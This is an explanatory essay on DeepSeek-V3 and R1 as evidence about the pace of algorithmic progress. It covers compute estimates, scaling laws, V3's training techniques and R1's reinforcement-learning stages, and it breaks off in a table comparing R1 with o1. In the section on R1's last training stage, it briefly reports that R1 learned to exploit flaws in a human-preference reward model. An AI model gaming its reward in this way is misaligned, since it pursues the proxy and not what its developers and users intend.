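# DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as evidence about the pace of algorithmic progress

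## Algorithmic progress and the trend before December 2024

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading US models at the time, and a training cost of $5.576 million. That figure covers chip time for the official training but not the research before it. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025.

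Many commentators in the US and China saw the cost as a break with the past. The policy analyst Gregory Allen, who disagreed with them, told Congress that they believed DeepSeek had proved that strong AI does not need huge numbers of advanced US chips. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* instead called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with DeepSeek, and the essay argues for strong chip controls, so his claim is worth checking against estimates that other people made before V3 existed. Such estimates exist, but they are rougher than confident talk of a trend would suggest.

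### Training compute and scaling laws

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers usually estimate it as about 6 × parameters × tokens, a rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. The rule leaves out a part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text, which is small for models of ordinary proportions.

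V3 needs one amendment, because it is a *mixture of experts*: its layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, the "experts", and each token passes through only a few. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on any one token. Only these *active parameters* do any arithmetic, so only these count, a convention that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out in its guide to estimating compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

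6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give an answer eighteen times too high.

Developers train language models in two stages. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes *pre-training* as training at massive scale on a simple task such as predicting the next word, and *post-training* as tuning the model to follow instructions, fit human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding and reasoning. Nearly all of V3's compute went into pre-training. R1 differs from V3 in its post-training, which matters here because the main estimate of the trend covers only pre-training.

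Models improve predictably as pre-training is scaled up. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the *loss* of each, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They found a *scaling law* in which the loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, when model size and data grow in the right proportion. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by about 3 per cent, and multiplying it by ten reduces it by about 11 per cent. These gains are small, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the abilities that users care about, such as writing code, tend to improve as the loss falls. A developer can therefore get a better model by spending more on compute, at a cost that is roughly predictable but rises steeply.

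### Algorithmic progress as a shift of the curve

On a graph of capability against training compute, the scaling law is a rising curve. *Algorithmic progress* shifts this curve to the left, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a $10 million training run yields a model that solves 40 per cent of important coding tasks, and a $100 million run yields one that solves 60 per cent. An innovation that halves the compute needed, a *compute multiplier* of 2, reduces those costs to $5 million and $50 million.

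The same shift gives a team with a fixed compute budget a better model. If the team uses 10²⁵ FLOP after the innovation, it gets a model that would have required 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. That larger number is the team's *effective compute*, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some chosen baseline. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of 2, and once in a while of 10. Four multipliers of 1.2 give a combined multiplier of about 2, if they simply multiply.

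"Algorithmic" progress usually includes better training data, because cleaner or better chosen text also reduces the compute needed for training, and the usual measurements cannot separate the two effects. Drawing the new curve parallel to the old one assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found much larger savings in big training runs than in small ones.

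### How fast the curve was moving

Estimates of algorithmic progress come either as an annual factor or as a *halving time*, the number of months it takes the compute needed for a fixed capability to halve. If that compute falls by a factor of *r* each year, the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *r*. The halving time is therefore 12 months at 2× a year, about 7.5 months at 3×, and 6 months at 4×.

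An early measurement of this kind came from OpenAI, in Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They calculated how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. For most designs, they reran the training, noted when the network matched AlexNet's accuracy, and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed up to that point. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.68× a year. Amodei cites the 1.68× figure in the essay on DeepSeek as the work of "my team" in 2020.

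This number is a poor guide to language models in 2024 and probably understates their rate of progress. It concerns images, and a level of performance that had long since become easy to reach. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) put the halving time for image classification at about nine months and argued that using such a low bar makes progress look slower than it is. Hernandez and Brown also found faster gains in machine translation, the closest task in their data to language modelling. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of close to 4× a year. But this rate comes from only one pair of systems, and the Transformer was a landmark advance.

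Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate from which most of the later argument starts. They collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use about 231, published between 2012 and 2023. Each result is a measure of how well the model predicts one of three standard bodies of text, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. The difficulty with such data is that the newer models had better designs and also far more compute. To pull the two apart, the team fitted a scaling law with the calendar built into it:

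$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *Y* the publication date and *Y*₀ a reference year. *E* is the loss that no amount of scale removes (the team mostly set it to zero, since they could not estimate it reliably from their data), and the remaining letters are constants to fit. Under this formula, a model of a given size, trained on a given amount of text, performs as if both were larger by a fixed percentage for every year since *Y*₀. Because compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and favoured those that best predicted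 the loss of models left out of the fit.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is 2.8× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The uncertainty is large, and it grew between drafts. The March 2024 preprint gave a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, while the NeurIPS 2024 version gave a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months. The estimate from their preferred version of the formula alone fell from 8.4 months to 6.1, which is nearly 4× a year.

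| Estimate | Task and period | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classification | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | Language pre-training, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Fast end of their interval | | 2 months | 64× |
| Slow end of their interval | | 22 months | 1.5× |

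The interval is so wide that a result can be far from the central estimate and still count as "on trend". For example, a model that matched one released a year earlier with a tenth of the compute would beat the central estimate by a factor of more than three and still fall well within the range.

In a cruder check in the preprint, Ho and colleagues took three well-known older models, GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Gopher, found later models that performed about as well, and compared the compute directly. The halving times were 5.9, 14.9 and 6.9 months. These results give some support to the middle of the range, but the choice of reference model alone changes the halving time by up to a factor of 2.5. The long extrapolation is less certain, because the estimated rate compounded from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold saving, and the team found no saving near that size directly in their data.

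Some of the limits matter particularly for V3. The data stop in 2023, and the paper warns that its method is unreliable over short periods, so it cannot show whether 2024 was an unusually fast year. The method also leaves out post-training, so it is relevant to V3 but hardly to R1. Finally, the formula lets efficiency vary only with the date, which assumes that every laboratory has the same methods at any given time. A single company with unusually good engineers would therefore appear as scatter around the fitted line.

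These estimates count operations, while the DeepSeek headline figure was in dollars, and dollar costs can fall much faster. Hernandez and Brown report that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, another image network, had fallen tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the cost of the same result by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and better use of those chips all contributed. Amodei's guess for early 2025, about 4× a year, seems to include some savings of this sort, since he notes that the 1.68× figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. If so, it is not quite the same quantity as the 3× of Ho and colleagues, even though the two numbers are close.

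### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The pace of algorithmic progress can mean two things. *Catch-up progress* is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls. *Frontier progress* is the improvement that better methods bring to the best capability reachable with a given amount of compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes much the same distinction. Its "access effect" is that greater efficiency lets developers with less money reach a given level of performance, and its "performance effect" is that everyone, including the richest developers, gets more performance for what they spend.

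There are good reasons to expect catch-up progress and frontier progress to have different rates, so the curve probably does not move in parallel. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable and can often read how others reached it. It can also train on the outputs of the stronger model, which is called *distillation*. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter points out that distillation does not fit the simple picture of effective compute. Distillation lets a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it does not make higher capabilities possible at 10²⁵ FLOP, so it produces catch-up progress without frontier progress.

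Catch-up measurements, however, may understate algorithmic progress, because they start only when a capability first appears. Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest savings may come earlier, in the work that makes the capability possible at all. Their example is Go, where simply scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo did.

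Catch-up is also much easier to measure than frontier progress. Measuring catch-up takes a release date, a test score and a compute estimate for each model. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what the old methods would have achieved with today's compute, and hardly anyone pays for a very large training run with old methods. Researchers extrapolate from small runs instead, and those extrapolations may not hold at larger scale.

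V3 is mainly evidence about catch-up. DeepSeek came close to models that already existed, and it could have done so at low cost whether the frontier was moving quickly or had stalled. It published the parameter and token counts needed to calculate V3's training compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the compute behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is the main gap in the comparison. Treating V3 as evidence about the frontier also requires assuming that DeepSeek's methods would save as much in a far larger run and that the leading US companies had no equivalent methods. DeepSeek's report could not establish the second assumption.

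## December 2024: how DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a tenth of Llama 3.1's compute

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China under US export rules. The H800 has the H100's computing power but a slower network connection, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* measures the run in *GPU-hours* (one chip running for one hour). Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Extending the length of text the model can handle from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

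The usual comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024 and the largest open model before V3. It is a *dense* model, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. Meta trained it on up to 16,000 H100s, and training took 30.84 million GPU-hours according to its model card.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion | 0.6 |
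| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.5 |
| Chip time | 2.79 million GPU-hours | 30.84 million GPU-hours | 11.1 |
| Operations per chip per second | about 340 trillion | about 340 trillion | 1.0 |

Almost all of the difference in compute comes from V3 having fewer active parameters, since the two companies trained on nearly the same amount of text. Each of DeepSeek's H800s did about as many useful operations per second as each of Meta's H100s, so the saving in chip time came from V3 needing fewer operations.

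These compute figures leave out part of the attention calculation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, includes it and gives 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a ratio of just under ten.

A model with fewer active parameters takes less compute to train, but it normally performs worse. DeepSeek had to maintain quality while keeping a more complicated design from leaving chips idle. The table lists the main techniques.

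| Technique | Effect on training cost | Effect on running cost | New in V3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Large cut in operations | Large cut in operations | No |
| Load balancing without an auxiliary loss | Small gain in quality per operation | None directly | New at this scale |
| Multi-head latent attention | Little direct effect | Large cut in memory | No, from DeepSeek-V2 |
| Multi-token prediction | Some gain in quality, small added cost | Faster text generation | New at this scale |
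| 8-bit training | Less chip time, same number of operations | Less memory | New for a large open model |
| Overlapping communication with computation | Less chip time, same number of operations | Less waiting | New scheduling method |

For several of these DeepSeek published *ablation tests*, in which it trained two models that differed in a single feature and compared the results.

### Mixture of experts

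A Transformer is a stack of layers, and V3 has 61. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In 58 of the layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward block with 257 smaller ones called experts. One is a *shared expert* that processes every token. The other 256 are *routed experts*, and each token uses only eight of them.

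The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. The layer compares this list with a learned list for each routed expert and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

Epoch AI, in an essay on R1, worked out how many parameters the routed experts hold:

58 layers × 256 experts × 3 matrices × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653 billion.

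The routed experts hold 97 per cent of the model's parameters. Each token uses 8 of the 256, or one thirty-second, which is about 20 billion parameters. The other 17 billion active parameters are mostly in the attention steps and the shared experts. This reduces the arithmetic in both training and later use, but the operator still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. DeepSeek therefore generates text with V3 on groups of at least 320 chips.

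Mixture-of-experts layers for language models go back to at least 2017. Raschka's online survey of open model designs traces the shared expert to a 2022 paper on a system called DeepSpeed-MoE. DeepSeek's own contribution, in early 2024, was to use many small experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that a developer can cut each expert into several pieces and activate proportionally more of them, which gives more possible combinations for the same amount of arithmetic. A token that uses one of 32 large experts has 32 options, while a token that uses eight of 256 experts, each an eighth of the size, has about 400 trillion.

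DeepSeek had already used this design in V2, which has 236 billion parameters and activates 21 billion. Meta decided against mixture of experts for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a dense model was the safer choice for stable training. V3's training was stable as well, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Meta switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in 2025.

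DeepSeek did not publish an ablation comparing V3's design with a dense model trained on the same data. Estimates of the run's largest compute saving therefore rely on comparisons between finished models from different companies, which also differ in many other ways.

### Load balancing

Without a correction, the model tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts improve, which makes them more likely to get later tokens, while the rest learn little. The chips that hold the busiest experts also become a bottleneck. The standard remedy is an *auxiliary loss*, a penalty for uneven use that developers add to the training objective. This works, but it partly optimises the model for evenness at the expense of predicting text.

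DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount. The bonus affects only which experts a token goes to. The weights for adding up their outputs still come from the original scores. (V3 also kept a very weak auxiliary loss, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.)

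DeepSeek tested this on models with 16 billion and 229 billion parameters. In the larger model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 70.7 to 74.5 per cent, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. The loss on the Pile, a large, varied text collection, fell by 0.6 per cent.

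The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that a 0.6 per cent lower loss is worth roughly 13 per cent more compute. That is a useful gain, but it is far smaller than the elevenfold difference in training compute between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

A further experiment weakens the case for the bonus itself. In models with 1 billion parameters, the final loss was 2.258 with an auxiliary loss that required balance within each text, and 2.253 with the bonus. It was also 2.253 with an auxiliary loss that required balance only across a whole batch of texts. Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The gain seems to come from the looser requirement, which lets experts specialise in a subject and can be applied through either the bonus or the batch-wide auxiliary loss.

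### Multi-head latent attention

In the attention step, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a *key* and a *value*, which all later tokens use. When the model writes an answer, it stores these in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. This store, the *key-value cache*, grows with the length of the conversation and can limit how many users a chip can serve at once.

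Each layer of V3 has 128 parallel attention "heads", and each head needs a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token. With standard attention, V3 would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into one list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct them for each head. Another 64 numbers encode the token's position. The cache therefore holds 576 numbers per token in each layer, about 57 times fewer than with standard attention.

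Few developers still use standard attention in large models, so Llama 3.1 is a fairer comparison. It also saves memory, by letting groups of heads share keys and values. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 uses 70 kilobytes of memory per token and Llama 3.1 405B uses 516, about seven times as much.

This mainly lowers the cost of running the model. Pre-training uses no such cache, although DeepSeek also compresses another part of the attention step to save memory there. When the model generates text, the technique uses less memory but more arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

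Latent attention could still have reduced the compute needed for training indirectly, by giving a better model for the same compute. DeepSeek introduced it with V2 in May 2024, and in the V2 report's ablation tests, it did slightly better than standard attention, while sharing keys and values did worse. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, because the compressed lists hold less information than the originals. They suspect the gain comes from the separate handling of position, which DeepSeek did not test on its own. Epoch AI also questions how far these results can be trusted. DeepSeek has since changed the design again, and Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes the compressed attention in its V4 model.

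### Multi-token prediction

DeepSeek added a one-layer module to V3 so that the model predicts the next two tokens during training instead of one. This gives the model more to learn from at each position in the text and may push it to prepare for what comes later. The idea comes from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues. Patel and colleagues write that nobody had used it at this scale before.

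In the ablation tests, most scores improved. HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 53.7 in a model with 229 billion parameters, and GSM8K rose from 25.4 to 31.4 in one with 16 billion. Loss on the Pile fell only from 0.658 to 0.657 in the larger model and did not change in the smaller one, so the scaling law can't be used to convert this gain into a compute multiplier. Wang and Kantarcioglu also point out that the tests don't account for the extra training time. That time is probably small, since the module adds one layer to 61, but DeepSeek gives no figure.

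The benefit for running cost is clearer. The operator can discard the module after training, or use it to guess one token ahead while the main model checks the guess. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90 per cent of these guesses were right, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

### 8-bit training

Meta trained Llama 3.1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format, while DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format. NVIDIA gives the H100's theoretical peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 989 trillion in BF16, so the change can double the speed. Values stored in 8 bits also need half the memory and network traffic. But FP8 doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't explain the fall from Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴.

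Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so developers usually rescale a whole table of numbers to make the largest one just fit. If that number is unusually large, the others shrink towards zero and lose precision. DeepSeek gave a separate scale to every group of 128 activations (the intermediate results for a token) and every 128 × 128 block of parameters, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own group or block.

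A second problem was that the H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up a long series of 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. Its software therefore moves the total into a more precise format after every 128 products. Parts of the model that are sensitive to rounding, including attention and the scoring of experts, stayed at higher precision throughout.

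DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The losses differed by less than 0.25 per cent. By the same conversion as before, that is equivalent to losing at most about 5 per cent of the compute, while FP8 is up to twice as fast. But when DeepSeek used coarser groups for one part of the calculation, training of the 16-billion-parameter model broke down.

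Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues write that no large open model had used it before V3. As for closed models, Patel and colleagues state that leading US labs had been training in FP8 "for some time", though they give no evidence. If they are right, FP8 helps explain why V3 was cheaper to train than Llama, but it gave DeepSeek no advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

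### Communication between chips

A mixture of experts adds network traffic. DeepSeek spread the 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's eight experts were mostly on other chips. In each of those layers, the system had to send the token's 7,168 numbers to those chips and bring the results back, for each of the 14.8 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI estimated how long the outward trip alone would take. It assumed 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and a separate copy for each of the eight experts:

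2 bytes × 8 × 7,168 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes.

It also assumed that everything travels over InfiniBand, the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip:

10²⁰ bytes ÷ (2,048 × 50 gigabytes per second) ≈ 11 days and 7 hours.

The return trip adds more, and the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, roughly doubles the total. Epoch AI concluded that communication alone could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.

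It did not, partly because DeepSeek sent less data than the estimate assumes. V3 can use experts on at most four servers for each token. The software sends the token to each server once over InfiniBand, then passes it to the right chips over NVLink, the connection inside the server, which is about three times as fast. The outward trip also uses 8-bit numbers. Sending four copies at one byte per number, instead of eight at two bytes, reduces the 11 days to about three. The return trip stays at 16 bits to protect accuracy. Even so, DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computation.

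DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe to communicate and calculate at the same time. The system splits the training data into small batches and works on two of them together, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. While one batch's data is moving across the network, the chip does calculations for the other. Of the chip's 132 processing units, 20 handle communication and do no training arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues found that the chips were still idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step because of gaps in the schedule.

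DualPipe was new in V3, though it builds on earlier scheduling methods. The limit on the number of servers per token extends a rule from V2. The V3 report uses formulas to compare DualPipe's idle time with that of two older methods, but gives no timed comparison for the full run. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite later work showing that DualPipe didn't need to feed in batches from both ends of the model.

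### Why the run was not cheaper

After R1's release, some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated V3's training cost. Epoch AI thought the reported figures were, if anything, surprisingly high for a model of this design.

Its argument depends on *utilisation*, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek used the plug-in card (PCIe) version of the H800, with an FP8 peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second. On that assumption, utilisation is 340 ÷ 1,500, or about 23 per cent.

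That assumption was probably wrong, because Zhao and colleagues later described DeepSeek's chips as the faster SXM version. If those chips have the same peak as the H100, 1,979 trillion, utilisation falls to about 17 per cent, which is slightly harder to explain.

DeepSeek's own figure is much higher, at 39 to 44 per cent, mainly because Zhao and colleagues divide by the BF16 peak, which is half as large. They also count the attention arithmetic, which raises the speed from 340 trillion operations per second to between 385 and 432 trillion, depending on the counting convention. Measured this way, V3's utilisation looks similar to Llama 3.1's, which Meta reports as 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, or 38 to 43 per cent of the BF16 peak.

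The FP8 peak is the better estimate of V3's maximum speed, because most of its multiplications were in FP8, although the parts kept at higher precision could not reach it. Both ways of counting fit the explanation that FP8 could have made DeepSeek's chips up to twice as fast as Meta's, but the overheads of a mixture of experts used up nearly all of that gain. If DeepSeek had reached 40 per cent of the FP8 peak, the same share that Meta reached of its own peak, V3's pre-training would have taken about 1.2 million GPU-hours, less than half of what it did take.

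This difficulty has not gone away. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a utilisation of 21 per cent of the BF16 peak on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, counting only active parameters and leaving out attention. The matching figure for V3 is 35 per cent. The newer chips are much faster and therefore harder to keep busy, but V3's training clearly was not badly run.

### Techniques or data

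V3 needed much less compute than Llama 3.1 405B because it uses a mixture of experts. It is harder to explain how a model with so few active parameters could be as good, but its training data may matter as much as its design.

DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, under the same conditions. V3 was far ahead in mathematics (61.6 to 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems), programming (65.2 to 54.9 on HumanEval) and Chinese (90.1 to 72.5 on the exam C-Eval). V3 was level with Llama or behind it on several English tests of common sense and reading. Llama led by 56.8 to 51.3 on RACE-High, which uses reading passages from school exams. Llama was also slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, with a loss of 0.542 against V3's 0.548.

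We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had chosen its data differently. Compared with V2, it did raise the share of mathematics and code and remove more duplicate text, though it does not publish the proportions. Meta reports that a quarter of Llama's data was mathematics and reasoning and 17 per cent was code, so Llama was not short of either. Meta also has evidence that suitable data can substantially improve a small model. When it finished training an 8-billion-parameter Llama with practice problems from GSM8K and MATH, scores on the two tests rose by 24.0 and 6.4 per cent. Doing the same with the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved its scores.

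Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, helps to separate the two explanations. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of Llama's total. In DeepSeek's tests it still beat Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU (85.0 to 84.4), GSM8K (88.3 to 83.5) and MATH (54.4 to 49.0). A developer could therefore match Llama on tests of this kind with a fifth of the compute and without a mixture of experts or latent attention, most likely because of better-targeted data. V3 used 2.4 times less compute than Qwen and scored higher on nearly every test, so DeepSeek's techniques and data together account for at least a 2.4-fold saving in compute.

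The text-prediction results point the other way. By the rough conversion used above, a 1.1 per cent difference in loss on the Pile corresponds to about 25 per cent of the compute, which would make V3 about nine times as efficient as Llama. Practice on exam-style questions cannot easily explain that. But the Pile is not a neutral test of design either. Qwen's loss on it was 18 per cent higher than Llama's, and the fivefold difference in compute should account for only about 8 per cent. The rest presumably reflects Alibaba's training data.

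Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's compute and is clearly weaker. It attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, mainly in the model's design, and would not be surprised if DeepSeek's data were better too. The available comparisons thus put the contribution of V3's techniques between about twofold and about ninefold. Narrowing that range would require training a dense model on DeepSeek's data, which DeepSeek has not released.

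## January 2025: how R1 matched OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It was the first *reasoning model*, a model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, or *chain of thought*, before it answers. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users and kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download R1 and read its chain of thought. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent a week later, on 27 January.

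Amodei found that drop "baffling" and thought V3, which had been public for a month, was the real innovation. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could watch it reason. Since R1 differs from V3 only in its post-training, it is mainly evidence about how cheaply a developer can teach an existing model to reason.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took V3 as it stood after pre-training and trained it only on questions whose answers software can check, with no worked examples to imitate. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and software scored them. A mathematics answer earned 1 point if the final result matched the reference and 0 if it did not, while code had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for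 putting its reasoning and final answer between the right markers.

The software next compared each score with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its *advantage*. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. To keep the training stable, DeepSeek capped how much any one update could gain from changing a token's probability. It also added a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, which it replaced every 400 steps.

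DeepSeek had introduced this method, *group relative policy optimisation*, in earlier work. The usual alternative trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the score. DeepSeek's method compares answers within a group instead, so it doesn't need the second model. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, the older method did nearly as well once DeepSeek had tuned it carefully, so the newer method's advantage is mainly that it takes less computation and is easier to use.

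If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model must therefore be good enough to get some answers right. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve on its main mathematics test, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Epoch AI concluded that most of the difficulty was in having a base model as good as V3.

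DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not taught the model to check its work, although V3's pre-training text contained plenty of mathematics and code, and so presumably many examples of people checking theirs.

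### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek built R1 in four further steps and published the model's scores after each one.

| Model | Step | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | V3 base, fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
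| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | V3 base, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

Codeforces is a programming contest, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to ordinary requests.

To make the readable examples, DeepSeek collected correct answers from R1-Zero, had V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and had people check the result. Of the 800,000 later examples, about 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek sampled several answers from Dev2 and kept only correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and DeepSeek took part of them from V3's post-training data.

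The last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the final 400, because R1 learned to exploit that model's flaws when it trained on those rewards for longer.

R1-Zero was already within two points of the finished R1 on AIME. The later training steps mainly made the model's output more readable and the model better at programming and more useful for general requests.

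### R1 and o1 on the same tests

DeepSeek published scores for both models on eleven measures.

| Test | What it measures | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | **91.8** | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | **75.7** | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | **47.0** | 30.1 |
| DROP | Reading | 90.2 | **92.2** |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | **79.8** |
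| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4 | **97.3** |
| Codeforces (rating) | Competitive programming | **2,061** | 2,029 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | Competitive programming | **96.6** | 96.3 |
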